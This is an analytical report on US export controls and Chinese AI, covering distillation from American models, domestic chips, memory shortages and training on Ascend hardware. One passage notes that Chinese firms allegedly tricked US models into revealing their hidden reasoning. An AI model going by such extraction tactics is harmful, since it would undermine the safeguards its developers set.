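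The technology writer Ben Thompson takes the opposite view, that distillation matters more with reinforcement learning because a strong American model can grade each attempt. Lambert replies that this would be far too expensive and slow. Cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, since grading 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would cost $15 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, which Moonshot could easily afford. Speed and secrecy are better objections, because chips would sit idle waiting for the grades and 1.5 trillion tokens of grading requests would be hard to hide.

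Distillation has probably helped newcomers and middling developers most, since their models have more to gain from training on a stronger model's outputs. It matters less to a company with ByteDance's resources. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that ByteDance's leaders have told staff that the company does not distil and that they want to build models with 5 to 10 trillion weights. It also describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a move away from "distillation plus reinforcement learning" towards much larger pretraining.

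### The accusations and the crackdown

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models without permission. Such complaints became much more frequent in 2026. Asia Times reports that OpenAI repeated the charge in a memorandum to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and alleged that MiniMax alone had made at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* describes an April memo on distillation campaigns in which Michael Kratsios of the White House named China.

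On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) lists the companies as Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu. They allegedly used ordinary developer accounts, grey-market resellers and bulk subscriptions, and tricked the models into outputting their reasoning, which American companies usually hide.

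The most prominent replies to the distillation charge came from Beijing. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *美三机构联合指控中国AI企业“工业规模蒸馏”* (2026), reports that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own work and to open cooperation. The commerce ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it.

Outsiders can't easily check the accusations. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* says it is most likely impossible to be certain that a company has used a closed model's outputs. Early DeepSeek models sometimes called themselves ChatGPT, which CSIS treats as strong evidence, although a model could have learned to do that from ChatGPT text on the web. American companies have better evidence because they can see the suspicious accounts, but they compete with the accused. Seth (2026),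 in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic cited distillation when it called in July for tighter export controls.

The scale is uncertain too. The advisory mentions millions of requests and billions of tokens, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per request. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. That would be 200 billion tokens at a thousand per exchange, or 2 trillion at 10,000, which is Lambert's guess for MiniMax's exchanges. Even the lower figure is 50 times the number of tokens DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students.

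OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their detection and blocking. The advisory also recommended quietly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could do more damage than a ban, because a developer might train on bad data without knowing it.

The effects soon reached Zhipu. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. One of them said the new safeguards were part of the reason for the delay, and that the November chip rule could push the release into 2027. If several Chinese developers miss releases in the first half of 2027, it will be hard to tell how much was due to losing chips and how much to losing models to distill from. The chip rule is therefore a less clean test of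 the narrowing hypothesis than its sudden arrival would suggest.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in October DeepSeek's researchers put their lag behind the best American models at three to six months, and thought it could grow to nine if they lost access to distillation completely. This is a second-hand account of an internal estimate, but the numbers are plausible. In the table of lags above, losing about half of a developer's compute increases its lag from six months to nine, and losing almost three quarters increases it from three months to nine. Distillation would therefore be equivalent to having two to four times as much compute, close to Epoch AI's "several-fold".

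A nine-month lag would leave DeepSeek within the twelve-month limit on the day of a release. To stay within the limit, it would need a better model every three months, compared with every six to nine months at its present lag. Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases if it also loses its chips abroad. A developer might survive either loss alone, but one that suffered both would spend most of its time outside the limit.

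### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Some observers think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become efficient. CSIS quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, calling China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions. The H800 gives this argument some support, because the American rules made its links slow, and several of DeepSeek's methods, such as DualPipe, are especially useful when links are slow.

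The rest of V3's design fits the argument less well. Mixture-of-experts models need more communication between chips, so slow links were a reason to avoid them. Google had worked on such models for years, and the French company Mistral released one in December 2023. Compressed attention saves memory, but the H800 had as much memory as the H100. Any company that pays for chips would want both compressed attention and 8-bit training.

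CSIS similarly objects that American companies and High-Flyer were already pursuing efficiency before the controls, because efficiency saves money everywhere. It also asks how far Chinese developers would have got with the same talent and more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

DeepSeek may also have had better chips than the argument assumes. In early 2026, according to Deccan Herald, a senior American official said the company had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import. If the official was right, scarcity alone can't explain how DeepSeek built that model.

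There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that the controls changed what Chinese researchers worked on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found a shift towards methods that need less computing power. Zhipu's recent releases may be another example. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights but, by its own account, performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion.

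Even if the controls did lead to efficiency gains, these would not necessarily help Chinese developers catch up. American companies can read the same papers and apply the methods to far more chips, as CSIS says they were already doing by early 2025. A published method increases the number of Chinese developers mainly by spreading within China, where it enables companies that could not have invented it to train a model.

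### More developers but less independence

The developers that have spread these methods most widely have also made Chinese models more alike. DeepSeek's papers and weights let others skip years of work, but they also led several companies to similar designs. Distillation ties a model more closely to the one whose outputs it is trained on. Epoch AI mentions attempts to trace such ties through the words that models overuse. Based on this evidence, DeepSeek may have switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of training data, though Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust the method.

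The September advisory names all four clear frontier developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu). If it is right, they have been learning from the same few American models. Suppose, as before, that each developer has a 20% chance of developing a certain flaw on its own. Suppose also that all four learn from one model that has a 20% chance of having the flaw and, if it does, a 50% chance of passing it to each of them. The chance that all four end up with the flaw then rises 17-fold, from 0.16% to about 2.7%, even though each company pretrains its own model.

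Chinese developers that distill from the same American models are also exposed to the same decisions by the companies in San Francisco that make them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States. It singles out distillation because distillation may contribute a lot and American companies could act to limit it. Open weights make limiting it harder, because a Chinese developer that loses access to Claude can still distill from Kimi or GLM, including whatever those models learned from Claude.

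A developer that stops distilling other developers' models needs more compute to stay as close to the frontier. ByteDance probably has enough compute to do this, and Moonshot tried to do it with Kimi K3, but the November rule has put much of Moonshot's compute at risk. If American companies stop distillation, China will probably have fewer frontier developers, and those that remain will be more independent of one another.

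## Whether the controls sped up China's own AI chips

Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, and by late 2026 they could not meet demand. American export controls contributed to both the sales and the shortage. Bans on the best foreign chips sent buyers to Chinese suppliers, while restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory limited how many chips those suppliers could make.

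### From a design to a working server

Four companies design most of China's AI chips: Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. They send their finished designs to a foundry, which makes the chips. American rules keep most foreign foundries from making Chinese AI chips, so SMIC, China's largest foundry, usually makes them.

SMIC prints circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced machines for this use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC ordered one in April 2018, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC still relies on older machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print details too fine for a single exposure, it splits a layer into several patterns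 and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure takes machine time, and more chips fail because the patterns have to line up almost perfectly.

With this method, SMIC has been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC was already selling in 2018. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found a newer SMIC process in a Huawei phone chip, but its transistors were less densely packed than those in TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

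In 2025 Epoch AI put SMIC's reported yield (the share of chips that work) at below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. If a wafer has room for 80 large dies (the individual pieces of silicon), SMIC would get fewer than 40 working dies and TSMC 72. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies in one processor, so the same wafer would supply fewer than 20 processors at SMIC and 36 at TSMC.

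A packaging company then mounts the processor beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is a pile of memory chips connected by thousands of vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin it. If each layer in a stack of eight had an 85% chance of being sound, only 27% of stacks would work (0.85⁸).

Finally, a server maker links the processors together, and engineers adapt their software to them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, partly to make up for each chip's weakness, but data moves between them at less than half the speed of Nvidia's links. Huawei released its programming software, CANN, in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia released CUDA. Epoch AI reports that developers often find CANN unstable and poorly documented. The export controls place few direct restrictions on this last stage, and its problems come mainly from a shorter history and fewer users.

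### How many chips Chinese companies sell

The market research firm IDC has the most complete count for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* repeats the figures from Reuters.

| Supplier | Chips sold in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 256,000 | 6% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% |
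| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese suppliers | about 350,000 | 9% |

The last row, which includes Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, is what remains of the 1.65 million after subtracting the four named Chinese suppliers. A later article in Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, gives 265,000 for T-Head but otherwise the same numbers, so one of the two T-Head figures is probably a misprint.

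Chinese suppliers have quickly gained share in China's AI chip market. Nvidia had 90% to 95% of the market before the controls, though the higher figure is its own claim. For 2024, IDC counted about 820,000 Chinese chips in a market of 2.7 million, or 30%. In 2025, Chinese suppliers' sales doubled and their share rose to 41%.

These shares count chips, not computing power. Nvidia's 2.2 million can't have been mostly H20s, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought only about 1.5 million H20s in total from early 2024 to April 2025. The count must include many weaker cards, some unofficial imports, or both. Chinese chips also vary widely in computing power. Huawei sold about half of them in 2025 but accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, which puts T-Head's chips at an average of less than 0.3 H100e each.

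Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 were much lower than IDC's count of its sales. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by former National Security Council official McGuire, collects several of them. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough HBM. McGuire considered 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, and IDC's figure is slightly higher.

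Part of the gap may come from counting 910Bs and 910Cs as equal. If some of the 812,000 chips were older 910Bs, which have one die each instead of two, they would have needed less silicon and memory than the same number of 910Cs. If all of them were 910Bs, their dies would have been enough for 406,000 910Cs, almost exactly what Huawei's contacts predicted. The other likely explanation is that the Commerce Department estimated what factories in China could make, while Huawei was also selling chips with silicon from Taiwan.

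### The dies from TSMC

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions, but it later made Ascend dies for intermediaries that concealed the real customer. Epoch AI puts the total at over 2 million dies, and McGuire at nearly 3 million. The chips were officially for a Chinese company called Sophgo, but they matched the silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo in 2024, reported the matter to the authorities and says it has followed the rules.

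These dies could explain the gap between the Commerce Department's estimate and IDC's count. If SMIC supplied 200,000 of the 812,000 processors, the other 612,000 would have needed about 1.2 million TSMC dies at two per processor, which is well within either total.

Nobody outside Huawei knows how many dies are left. The table gives rough dates for when the stock would run out, assuming Huawei used 200,000 dies in 2024, sold 812,000 two-die processors in 2025 and continued at the same pace.

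| Dies obtained from TSMC | Dies from SMIC each year from 2025 | TSMC dies left at the end of 2025 | Stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | None | 0.2 million | February 2026 |
| 2 million | 400,000 | 0.6 million | June 2026 |
| 3 million | None | 1.2 million | September 2026 |
| 3 million | 400,000 | 1.6 million | April 2027 |

The dates would be earlier if packaging ruined some of the dies, or if Huawei sold more than 200,000 chips in 2024, as IDC's total for that year suggests. They would be later if a shortage of memory slowed production. Under most plausible combinations of these factors, the stock runs out in 2026. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the 910C was no longer available. This is consistent with a dwindling stock, but high demand could also explain it.

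Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has a different design, so it cannot use the old dies. The first version, the 950PR, went on sale around March 2026. Huawei's roadmap lists a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the 950 series, or about 0.5 H100e. Its total processing performance is 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C. McGuire thinks the drop suggests that SMIC struggles to make powerful chips in quantity, and suspects that TSMC made most or even all of the earlier chips. The comparison slightly understates the 950's capability because, unlike the 910C, it handles 8-bit floating-point numbers directly. But a company with plenty of good dies would be unlikely to plan a successor with less raw performance.

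*AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. That is roughly 140,000 to 370,000 H100e, or 280,000 to 730,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei's 2025 sales would come to about 620,000 H100e if all the chips were 910Cs, or about 460,000 if half were 910Bs. Huawei may therefore supply less computing power in 2026 than in 2025, even if it sells a similar number of chips. In that case, much of the apparent boom in Chinese chips would have come from chips that TSMC made in breach of the controls.

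### SMIC's capacity

Analysts often cite SMIC's full factories as evidence of an AI chip shortage. The 98% utilization rate that Benjamin Ho of Maybank quoted in November is slightly too high. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) gives 97.3% for the third quarter, up from 93.7% the quarter before and 95.8% a year earlier.

The figure also covers every kind of chip that SMIC makes. It is the company's total wafer output divided by its estimated capacity, which had grown to 1.117 million wafers a month, measured in the older 8-inch size (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). Consumer electronics brought in 40.6% of wafer revenue and phones 14.3%. Even the AI demand that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, described in November was for chips that manage power, store data or control other components (Ma, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*,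 2026).

Making a million two-die AI processors a year would take less than 1% of this capacity. It would require 2 million good dies, which at 40 per wafer is about 4,200 large wafers a month, or 9,400 in SMIC's 8-inch units. The bottleneck is therefore the small number of lines that can make 7-nanometre chips, which must also supply chips for Huawei's phones. SMIC can't simply move capacity from power chips to AI processors, because the advanced lines need different machines, which the controls restrict.

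### The shortage of memory

By late 2026, memory may have been an even tighter limit than silicon. *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (The Information) reports that CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, began producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, in the summer. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company planned to start regular production although only 20% to 30% of its output worked. *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (ServerNews, 2026) puts the usable share at little more than 20%. A company would normally wait for better yields, so CXMT's decision suggests that its customers were desperate or that the government was pressing it to start.

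*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was selling chips with its own brand of HBM but would not name the manufacturer. It plans to present its own HBM design at an engineering conference in February 2027, according to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (すまほん!!, 2026). Even with a good design, Huawei would still need a factory that can make it reliably.

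Some of the memory comes from South Korea illegally. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. In one scheme, a smuggler orders processors that are too weak to need a licence and has packaging companies attach HBM to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where technicians melt the solder, keep the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp. The scheme works because, under the December 2024 rule, whether a package needs a licence depends on its processor and not its memory. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

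A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of one HBM3E stack had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Nvidia's H200 uses six stacks, which would cost about $24,000 at that price. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for an Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that this was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, and that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had also raised their prices.

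### The case that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the restrictions promoted self-reliance because Chinese companies had to find their own solutions. This could plausibly have happened in three ways.

The controls helped Chinese chipmakers most by guaranteeing demand. In 2022, a Chinese cloud company that could buy an A100 had little reason to choose a slower Chinese chip with unreliable software. After each round of controls, Chinese chips had to compete with a weaker Nvidia product, and from April 2025 often with none. T-Head and Kunlunxin could also count on their parent companies as customers. Cambricon, which sold 116,000 chips in 2025, expected to sell more than 500,000 of its Siyuan 590.

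Customers also had to do the tedious work of adapting their software. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their programs from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, and Kunlunxin offers tools that translate CUDA programs to run on its chips. Every company that adapts its software finds bugs, and its staff learn skills that make the next project easier. This helps less than it would if all the chips used one common system, because a program adapted for Huawei's chips may need adapting again for Cambricon's.

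Moore Threads and MetaX also raised about 8 billion and 4 billion yuan by listing in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren raised HK$5.6 billion by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investors would probably have paid less for these companies if Nvidia had been free to compete with them. But investors were putting money into AI companies everywhere at the time, and the three listings raised only about 17 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) in total, a twentieth of the latest national chip fund.

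The November 2026 rule on remote access may strengthen all of these effects. Kok and colleagues report that Chinese companies had treated domestic chips as a backup but were now prioritizing them.

### The case that China would have built the industry anyway

China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*. ITIF (2025), which opposes the controls, lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, both before the October 2022 rules, and 344 billion in 2024. If the 2024 fund had grown by the same proportion as the 2019 fund, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. The controls might explain the other 44 billion, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fund.

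Some of China's AI chip designers would exist even without the controls. Cambricon was founded in 2016, Baidu announced its first Kunlun chip in 2018, and Alibaba announced its first AI chip in 2019. Google and Amazon have also developed their own AI chips, although they were free to buy Nvidia's. A large cloud company has good commercial reasons to want a second supplier.

Huawei had an urgent reason to make chips in China well before 2022. The United States restricted Huawei's purchases of American technology in May 2019 and cut the company off from TSMC in 2020. This is strong evidence that the October 2022 rules did not cause Huawei's effort. It is weaker evidence against the general claim that export controls promote self-reliance, because the earlier restrictions were also export controls.

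Feith, who testified in favour of tighter controls, points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American restrictions. Finer (2026) told a House committee of knowing no evidence that China would slow its work on domestic chips even if it could buy better American ones. Both arguments imply that lifting the controls would not end the Chinese programme, but neither shows whether the programme would have had as many customers without the controls.

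McGuire's figures in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* suggest that Chinese chips are not catching up with American ones. The best American chips of late 2025 were about five times as powerful as Huawei's. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, and McGuire expected that percentage to fall. China's chip industry can grow quickly and still fall further behind, because Nvidia is growing too. The assessment also examines the opposing claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wanted to keep selling in China, that the country was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

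### Chip bans and tool bans

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. A ban on foreign AI chips raises demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on chipmaking tools, memory or foundry services reduces the supply of Chinese chips, and sales are limited by whichever is smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese designers could sell 0.5 million chips a year in competition with Nvidia and 4 million without it. Suppose too that Chinese factories could make 3 million a year with the best foreign tools and 1.5 million without them.

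| Foreign AI chips | Foreign tools and memory | Chinese chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | 0.5 million |
| Available | Restricted | 0.5 million |
| Restricted | Available | 3 million |
| Restricted | Restricted | 1.5 million |

On these numbers, the two bans together tripled sales, from 0.5 million to 1.5 million, although the tool ban halved what the chip ban alone would have achieved. But this result depends on the 0.5 million in the first row. With better tools, Chinese chips would also have been faster and cheaper, so more customers might have chosen them over Nvidia's. If Chinese companies could have sold 2 million chips in open competition, the two bans together would have reduced sales by a quarter.

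Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, takes roughly the second view. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he argues that without the controls, SMIC would have bought many EUV machines after its first and could have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. He also thinks better tools would have helped CXMT make HBM. He may be too optimistic about SMIC, since Samsung has had EUV machines for years and still struggles to compete with TSMC. But higher yields and a generation or two of progress would have been enough for SMIC to do much better than it has, even without matching TSMC.

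With the tool controls in place, the chip bans very probably increased sales of Chinese chips. Chinese companies bought twice as many in 2025, the year the H20 ban began, which is hard to explain otherwise. The tool controls almost certainly reduced the number and quality of Chinese chips available. Which effect was larger depends on how good SMIC would have become without them, and sales figures cannot settle that. Developers have clearly been worse off so far, because they lost access to better foreign chips and could not buy enough Chinese ones to replace them.

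Rising prices and long waits for chips suggest that supply had become the limiting factor by 2026. Testimony from the Washington think tank FDD (2026) quotes Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, as calling production capacity the main bottleneck. With supply limited, another ban on foreign chips would mostly raise prices in the short run. Higher prices would give chipmakers more money to expand, but SMIC still couldn't buy EUV machines.

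The supply limit is not fixed, however. Feith complains that China still buys enormous amounts of chipmaking equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies, and from American ones that ship from other countries. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the controls could backfire if the most important advances in AI take a decade or more, because China might become self-sufficient by then. If those advances come within two or three years, a delay in Chinese chipmaking is worth much more to Washington.

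### Beijing's limits on imports

Since 2025 the Chinese government has also kept Nvidia chips out. Washington lifted its ban on the H20 that July, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese officials then told companies to stop ordering the chip. McGuire thought this was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get permission to buy better chips. That explanation became less convincing in 2026, when Washington allowed the much faster H200 and Beijing held back most of those too. Feith suggests that some officials may have been waiting for Blackwell chips, while others wanted to make developers rely on Huawei.

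In July 2026 a senior US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first known deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). For most of the licensed chips that meant Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

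About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. They equal about 600,000 H100 equivalents, more than the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Washington had approved the sales, so American rules did not directly cause this part of the shortage.

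Beijing's import limits make sense as a way to reassure investors in new chip factories that customers won't return to Nvidia as soon as Washington loosens its controls. In the short run, the limits can't do much for Chinese chipmakers that have already sold everything they can make, and they leave developers with less computing power. Officials seem to recognise the problem. They dropped a demand that companies use domestic chips for training and, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne, told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for that purpose. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for serving models.

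The two governments' policies are partly linked, because Beijing would have less reason to fear dependence on Nvidia if Washington had never cut off supplies. But they affect the number of developers differently. Washington can't end the H200 shortage by issuing more licences while Beijing blocks imports, and Beijing can decide which developers get the chips it lets in. So far, several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. That is half the lower estimate of what a frontier developer needs, so it would help a company that already has a large cluster but would not be enough for a start-up that has just lost its chips abroad.

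## How far frontier models can be trained on Chinese chips

Meituan has probably pretrained a near-frontier model on Chinese chips alone, and Huawei may have done so a year earlier. There is no good evidence that any of the four clear frontier developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu) has managed it, though DeepSeek has reportedly tried.

A developer can use Chinese chips to pretrain a model from scratch, to adjust an existing model with further training, or to serve a finished model to users. Pretraining is the hardest of these, and a separate lineage requires it. Press accounts often say that a developer "trained" a model on Chinese chips when it used them for only part of the work.

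### Why training is harder than serving

A developer serves a large model from many separate groups of chips, each running its own copy. If a chip fails, the users of that group lose their answers, but the other groups keep working. In training, thousands of chips work on a single copy and have to combine their results after every step. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. Each failure could halt the whole run until the software replaced the chip and reloaded a recent checkpoint.

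Errors that don't stop a training run can do more damage than those that do. If a chip serving users returns a slightly wrong number, it spoils one answer, but in training the error enters the model's weights.

Chips also lose time waiting for each other. Kumar and Sahu write in *From Chips to LLMs* that chips running a large model spend up to 50% of their time on communication. When Huawei's engineers spread one model's layers over several groups of chips, the later groups had to wait for the earlier ones, which left chips idle about 30% of the time. Splitting the work into smaller pieces cut that to 6.8%.

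Most training software is written for Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI's data includes 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90% of which were trained on Western hardware. A team that switches to another chip often has to write its own operators, the small programs that carry out each kind of calculation. Nvidia's customers can usually get these ready-made.

### What Huawei offers instead

Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Along with its CANN software, Huawei offers HCCL, a library for moving data between chips, and MindSpeed, a package for training large models.

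*DeepSeek-V4* helps to explain why a linked system as large as CloudMatrix is useful. It calculates that, for V4's mixture-of-experts design, each gigabyte per second of link speed can keep about 6.1 trillion operations per second busy. An older Huawei cluster had links of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second between servers, enough for about 154 trillion operations per second. An Ascend 910B can do 376 trillion, so it would often be waiting for data. Epoch AI lists the 910C's link speed as 540 gigabytes per second, enough for over 3,000 trillion operations per second, which is several times what the chip can do. Traffic between CloudMatrix systems still has to use slower links.

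The system's 384 processors alone draw about 269 kilowatts, at 700 watts each, and Nvidia's B200 does roughly twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt. China has plenty of electricity, so this high power use is tolerable.

Skilled labour is harder to find. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) reports that when Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek began training models on Ascend chips in 2023, Huawei assigned several hundred people, and at the peak more than a thousand engineers worked on this at iFlytek's headquarters. If each engineer cost $100,000 a year, a thousand would cost $100 million a year, about seven times 01.AI's 2024 revenue.

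### The record so far

The table covers the main language models. Share of peak is the useful arithmetic a cluster did divided by the most its chips could have done at full speed.

| Model | Weights (active per token) | Chinese chips | What they did | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek Spark 3.5, January 2024 | Over 100 billion | Ascend | Pretraining, reportedly | Not published |
| Huawei Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 Ascend | All training | 52% |
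| Huawei Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | 718 billion (39 billion) | About 6,000 Ascend | All training | 30% |
| DeepSeek's successor to R1, 2025 | Not published | Ascend | Failed training run, reportedly | Not published |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Ascend, Cambricon | Serving; others did later training | Not published |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | About 50,000, reportedly Ascend | All training and serving | About 18% (estimate) |

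iFlytek was the first. Epoch AI identifies Spark 3.5 as the first language model that a developer reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. By June 2026 iFlytek had put much of a second Ascend cluster into service, planned for about 30,000 chips and aimed at models with a trillion weights. But outsiders have tested its models so little that nobody can say how close they are to the frontier.

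Baidu may be another case, since 数智前线 reports that the company trained ERNIE 5.1 on its own Kunlun chips. A better-documented Baidu project, described on Hugging Face, used over 5,000 Kunlun chips to continue pretraining an existing model that handles images and text.

Zhipu has trained at least one model on Ascend chips, an image generator called GLM-Image that it released in January 2026. GLM-Image has 16 billion weights, and training it was a far smaller job than training a frontier language model. Some press accounts said Zhipu also used Ascend chips to train GLM-5, the language model it released in February, but Zhipu's own statement about Chinese chips was about serving the model to users.

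### Huawei's Pangu models

The most detailed evidence is *Pangu Ultra* (2025), in which Huawei's Pangu team describes pretraining a model of the same name on 13.2 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, so pretraining took about 1.1×10²⁵ operations, over three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. If the chips were 910Bs, this would have taken about eleven weeks at the reported efficiency. The team reports none of the sudden jumps in training error that often spoil long runs.

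The second model, in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), is closer to what most Chinese developers now train. The team simulated about 10,000 possible designs and chose one that suited the chips. It is nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3's design, with the same number of layers, experts and attention heads. The engineers raised efficiency from 18.9% of peak to 30% by overlapping communication with computing, saving memory, and merging small operations into larger ones. That is well below the dense model's 52%, because experts on different chips have to exchange so much data. But the mixture-of-experts model needs about 3.5 times less arithmetic per token, so each chip could still process roughly twice as many tokens as with the dense model.

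At its best, the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 imply about 1,475 tokens per second per H800, so it took around six Ascend chips to do the work of one H800. By this rough comparison, hardware accounted for most of the gap and Huawei's software for only a small part. The H800 is 2.6 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek roughly doubled that advantage by training mostly with 8-bit numbers, which the 910B doesn't support in the form that training requires.

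Both Pangu models scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1 in Huawei's own tests. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, for example, Pangu Ultra got 80.8%, Pangu Ultra MoE 81.3% and R1 79.8%. R1 was about four months behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025, so models that equalled it in April and May would have been seven or eight months behind.

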